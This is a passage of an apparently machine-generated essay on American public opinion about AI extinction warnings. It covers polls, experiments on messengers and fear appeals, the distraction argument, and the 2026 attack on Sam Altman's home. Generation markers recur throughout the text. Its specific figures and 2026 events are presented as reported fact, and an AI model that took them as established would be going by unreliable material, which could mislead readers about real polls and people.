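Part of the explanation is that many people were already afraid. In October 2025 Android Central reported a Yahoo/YouGov poll in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55% of respondents to Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, after the publicity, Quinnipiac's figure was 53%. The question was about daily life, not extinction, but the similar figures suggest that the September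 warnings mostly reached people who were already pessimistic.

Films probably contributed to public worry about AI. Yam said a notable share of people who described AI's risks to Pew in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and she could not recall a film about a sinister smartphone. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, also brought up *The Terminator* to the Associated Press, though his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

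Distrust of the companies can also be a reason for fear. If AI is safe only when careful people control it, the less a person trusts those in control, the more dangerous AI will seem. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. The Reuters/Ipsos result also fits, because people who think the companies are doing too little are both criticising the companies and worrying about AI. For anyone who reasons this way, the two Quinnipiac figures are consistent.

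People may also believe a speaker they distrust if the speaker seems to be arguing against self-interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal who called for stronger courts was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor who did. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown in their own industry, and 69% of the people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed that news.

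In the Politico poll, as reported in Cumhuriyet's Turkish article *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, about half of respondents thought that AI executives sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Corporate communication specialists were divided too. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the former technology executive Steve Dowling called the warnings "part fundraising" and probably a little ego, while Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, said that some executives argue the warnings reflect real concern. People who think the warnings are sincere can still distrust the executives if they consider them reckless.

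The Münster ratings suggest something similar about competence. Quinnipiac asked about trust as a whole, so someone who thinks Amodei or Altman understands AI better than almost anyone but would put profit first would probably have answered "not so much" or "none at all". That person would still have good reason to listen when either man says his company's product is dangerous.

Some of the concern may also be shallow. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that future AI systems *could potentially* threaten human survival, which is easy to say yes to. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June, in which 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% of all the voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. People who thought extinction was *likely* would presumably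 rank AI higher, so some of these answers probably express a mood rather than a considered forecast. Jain's poll came before the September warnings, and some of those voters may have taken the question more seriously since.

The best-supported explanation is that most of these people feared AI and distrusted the companies before September, and that each opinion strengthens the other. Quinnipiac could test this by comparing concern among people who trust the leaders with concern among people who don't. Those who trust the leaders should be less afraid if distrust increases fear, but more afraid if people mainly believe AI is dangerous because the leaders say so.

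### Experiments that change the speaker

People can tell a pollster whom they trust and still pay little attention to a news story's source. To test this, researchers have to give different people the same message from different sources. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did this with 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Some read that AI helps the environment by saving energy, and others read that it uses as much electricity as whole countries. The text came either from a scientist or from a news outlet reporting scientists' findings. A control group read nothing.

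Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from –100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The other groups differed from it by these amounts:

| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | –28.4 | –30.4 |

The message had a large effect, but who delivered it had almost none. Of the many other answers the team compared, only how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it varied with the messenger. With that many comparisons, one such difference could easily arise by chance.

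The experiment compared two very similar sources, so it doesn't show that sources never matter. Neither had an obvious motive to mislead, and the journalist was only passing on what scientists had found. An AI executive or a campaigner might have produced a different result. But the earlier experiment gave a scientist's critic a conflict of interest, which made no measurable difference to what people believed. Both experiments used topics in which most readers had little at stake, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to someone forecasting their death.

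*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in China in April 2026, in which 635 adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock post about an AI risk on the social network Weibo. The post was attributed to one of six sources: an AI system, scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science influencers. The risk was either visible or invisible. Zhang measured participants' trust in AI and in science before and after they saw the post, as well as how credible they found it and how much they feared AI. Zhang has released the data but has not yet published the results.

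The experiment combined six sources with two kinds of risk, so about 53 people saw each version of the post and about 106 saw each source. A comparison between two groups of 106 will usually detect a difference of about 0.4 of a standard deviation but will often miss a smaller one. If people found scientists only slightly more credible than AI companies, the experiment would probably not show it.

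## What extinction warnings do to the people who hear them

In the experiment on AI and the environment, what people read changed their opinions far more than who had supposedly written it. Warnings of extinction might have large effects too. Critics' most common complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI does now, which is known as the distraction argument. Since an attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, some have also argued that apocalyptic language encourages violence. Campaigners worry instead that people hear the warnings, agree with them and do nothing.

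### The distraction argument

Critics have mostly made the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote it out as premises to see whether it holds up:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet.
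2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of AI today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the real harms of AI today.

The conclusion follows from its two premises, but the paper disputes both. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the spending and the fear. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Companies still respond to present harms that embarrass them. In February 2024, Google took its Gemini image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Later that year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

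Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always a fixed quantity. Worry about extinction may lead people to pay more attention to AI in general, and a law that deals with present harms may also reduce future ones. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that there could be some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean up their training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

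One of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check the objections. The point about ChatGPT is strong. The evidence about companies and politicians is dated because it predates Amodei's essay on slowing down and senators' rush to respond to Coxon. The paper also points to steady or growing interest in AI ethics, but interest might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

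Defenders of the distraction argument do not need all of the first premise either. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, has complained that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". His complaint depends only on officials and editors having limited time, whatever the companies want. AlgorithmWatch (2025) makes a milder complaint, saying that it takes long-term risks seriously but that ideas like superintelligence get "outsized attention" while existing models already need urgent regulation.

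Whether extinction warnings take attention away from present harms depends on how much total attention to AI grows. Suppose a senator's staff spend 100 hours a month on AI, 90 of them on present harms. Extinction then becomes a big story, and the share spent on present harms drops to 70%. If the total rises to 150 hours, present harms get 105 hours, 15 more than before. If the total stays at 100, they get 70 hours, 20 fewer than before. Evidence that extinction takes up a growing share of the discussion therefore doesn't show whether present harms get less attention.

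Some critics would put present harms first even if extinction warnings distracted nobody. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, and that working on present problems would help to prevent it anyway. This is an argument about the size of the risk. Calling something a distraction usually assumes that it matters less than what it interrupts, so whether it is bad for the warnings to draw attention away from present harms depends mostly on how large the risk is.

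### The direct test

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction make ordinary people care less about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

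Each participant was in one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

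These are the effects of reading the extinction headlines:

| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | –0.42 | +0.11 |

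The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, by about 7% of the scale. In most comparisons they also made people slightly more worried about present harms, though only the first experiment's increase of 0.18 is statistically solid. People in every group thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause present harms than existential ones.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which is what the distraction argument predicts. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none of the effects existed, three or four of 69 tests would look significant by chance. After they corrected for the number of tests, the fall was just short of the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment did not reproduce it, and the published figures suggest that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. A small distraction effect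 is still possible, but a large one is hard to reconcile with these results.

Participants could also rate everything as serious, whereas political attention involves choosing between issues. They read a few headlines once and answered straight away, which is not much like following the news for three years.

### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

The title of the Zurich paper is broader than its evidence. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to present ones. The experiments measured individuals' opinions, but Stilgoe's complaint is about institutions, and a parliament can neglect a problem even when voters care about it.

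*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

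There is a little evidence about newsrooms. In the articles that Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos sorted, existential risks were covered far less than harms such as lost jobs and deception. Extinction had not pushed other harms out of the news, at least up to October 2024, though nobody knows what the reporters who wrote about it would have covered instead.

The 2025 Paris summit offers a possible test of whether extinction warnings distract legislators from present harms. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, international conferences on AI concentrated on safety in 2023 and 2024, and policymakers then moved away from existential risk at Paris. If extinction had been crowding out present harms, governments should have done more about bias, privacy and misinformation after the summit than before. A researcher could compare the laws, budgets and hours of committee hearings devoted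 to these issues in the two periods, as well as grants from the foundations that fund AI research.

### Which messages move people

Some people who believe in extinction risk think that talking about it is bad tactics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, want the public to demand regulation that would reduce catastrophic risks, but they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

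In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk came fourth.

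The method ranks messages well, but it cannot show whether any of them would get anyone to write to a politician. A message that ranks last might still persuade people who hear it alone. Three messages are also a small sample for a theme. The mental health theme scored low mainly because of one message about a chatbot therapist. Without it, the theme's average would have been zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst. A better-written extinction message might have scored higher.

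Trippenbach and colleagues also report that few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the 2023 statement, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Ten months after the paper appeared, Coxon's post drew a very large audience. The idea that most people refuse to look at such a message is no longer plausible, though people who look at one may not go on to campaign about it.

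Warnings may be more persuasive when they include an example. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. In the first round, they heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second round, they heard the story of the Hugging Face break-in instead. Most had not known about it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

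Focus groups are small, and the firm had changed other parts of the script between rounds, so it can't be sure that the break-in made the difference. The firm was also looking for a script that would win support for regulation. Still, the result is consistent with the experience of the editor at The American Conservative, who changed his mind about AI agents because of the same event. The first round is probably more useful to campaigners. Participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the frightening part of the script may not have been necessary.

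### What changes after reading or listening

Two studies in 2026 asked people the same kinds of question before and after exposing them to strong warnings about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects people's views of it, and found little sign that it does. To check that a single reading session could change anyone's opinions, the study also gave 97 people a "doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks.

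Afterwards these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if opinions changed than if they did not, was 147,324 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. Readers' opinions about whether users or developers are to blame for harm and their expectations about AI replacing workers hardly changed. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views changed about humans losing control of AI.

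That last result is odd, since loss of control is close to what the articles warned about. The packet may have made readers gloomier about AI without convincing them of a particular disaster. The design may also explain the result, because Hou and colleagues used different questions before and after for both loss of control and safety testing. The change on safety testing could partly reflect the change of questions, so the result about AI's effect on society is more trustworthy.

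The Harvard event was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, answered a moderator's counterarguments for about 35 and then took questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% of them did not change their answer.

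The effect depended on how much people already knew. Among the 15 who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it.

This is weak evidence about the public. The audience had chosen to attend, and they answered in the same room where they had just heard the case for worrying. Soares, who made that case, is also one of the two people who wrote up the results. Newcomers may have learned something, or they may have been agreeing with the only expert they had heard. To find out which, the organisers would have to ask them again some months later, preferably after they had also heard a speaker on the other side.

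### Belief without urgency

Many more people accept that extinction is likely and carry on as before. In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Only about 2% did both, since 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

The published figures imply that about 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI as a top issue, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. Those figures are rounded, so the true gap could be somewhat wider or narrower. But expecting extinction made surprisingly little difference to what people wanted politicians to deal with.

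Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. He compares it to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. Alternatively, some respondents may have been thinking of a distant century, or may doubt that politicians could do anything. Someone behind on the rent also has good reason to use one of their two choices on the cost of living. A poll could help distinguish between these explanations by asking people when they expect extinction and whether they think a government could prevent it.

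Over three years of warnings, concern that AI will end humanity has grown among American liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% are now, while the figure for conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The trend does not show what the warnings did, because other things happened in those years, including a Republican president championing the industry. But it is evidence against the idea that repeated warnings steadily frighten the whole population.

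### What research on fear appeals adds

Health and road safety campaigns have long used fear appeals, such as the diseased lungs on cigarette packets. Researchers still disagree about how well they work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes one camp that thinks they provoke defensive reactions and succeed only in very rare cases, and another that finds they improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has favoured fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance has called them ineffective.

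Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest that the effect of fear appeals depends on the circumstances. *Misinformation lingers in memory* summarises two of them. Witte and Allen found that fear appeals make a threat seem more severe and can change behaviour, at least when people believe they can protect themselves. Tannenbaum and colleagues found them particularly effective under specific conditions. Fear appeals also seem to work better for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for habits.

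Changes in opinion are easier to find than changes in behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured what people did, and it found no difference in how many got a tetanus vaccine. When Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to encourage vaccination, belief in the false link between vaccines and autism instead went up.

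None of this research was about extinction, but the condition about self-protection probably matters here. Parents frightened by a vaccination campaign can book an appointment. Someone frightened by Hubinger's 10% can only vote, write to a representative or join a campaign, and may reasonably doubt that any of these will work. That would explain the poll fairly well. It also suggests that a warning should do more when it comes with a specific, believable request. The focus groups give this some support, since conservatives in them preferred particular rules to "more regulation".

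### The attack on Sam Altman's home

A frightened person could also decide to use violence to avert the threat. Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, which set fire to an outside gate but hurt nobody. Less than an hour later, police say, the same man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026) reports that officers arrested him there with a jug of kerosene.

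The suspect is a 20-year-old community college student from Texas. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to a federal complaint, he had written about "our impending extinction" and had travelled to San Francisco intending to kill Altman. Prosecutors say he was carrying a document that urged others to go after other named targets. In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that his lawyer blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", and that his parents said he had recently become ill. The judge ordered a mental health evaluation.

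Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that believing the end is near makes people more willing to take extreme action. Abrams compares the attack with the bombings by Ted Kaczynski, who thought industrial society was a disaster for humanity, and with the Zizians, a fringe rationalist group that has been linked to six deaths. Abrams also cites the Islamic State, which used apocalyptic prophecies to recruit, and wants AI leaders to be open about risks but to stick to facts and avoid "doomerism".

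The suspect's writings are good evidence that he feared extinction but much weaker evidence that public warnings caused the attack. If his lawyer is right, his illness might have led him to fear something else if he had never heard of AI. Altman suggested that a critical profile in the *New Yorker* that week may have played a part. Abrams lists cases but does not show that attacks on technology companies rise after waves of warnings, which the argument requires. Still, it would be surprising if a message that reached hundreds of millions of people never contributed to a crime.

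Even if the warnings did contribute to the attack, that would not make them false. If a reader of the 1898 warning about asbestos had set fire to a factory, asbestos would have been just as dangerous. Altman, who had more reason than most to blame the warnings, wrote after the attack that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified."

The charge that extinction warnings encourage violence is stronger against the way some people warn than against warning itself. Someone who believes that death is certain and that no lawful remedy can work has fewer reasons for restraint than someone who has heard that the risk is 10% and that Congress has a bill to address it. So a speaker who inflates the probability, or dismisses every peaceful response as hopeless, takes a risk with other people's safety that a careful speaker avoids. Campaigners can also say that violence is wrong and would not work, since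 the other companies would keep building the same technology if one chief executive were killed.

In December, the suspect wrote on the campaign group PauseAI's online chat server that it was "time to actually act". The Decoder (2026) reports that a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned.
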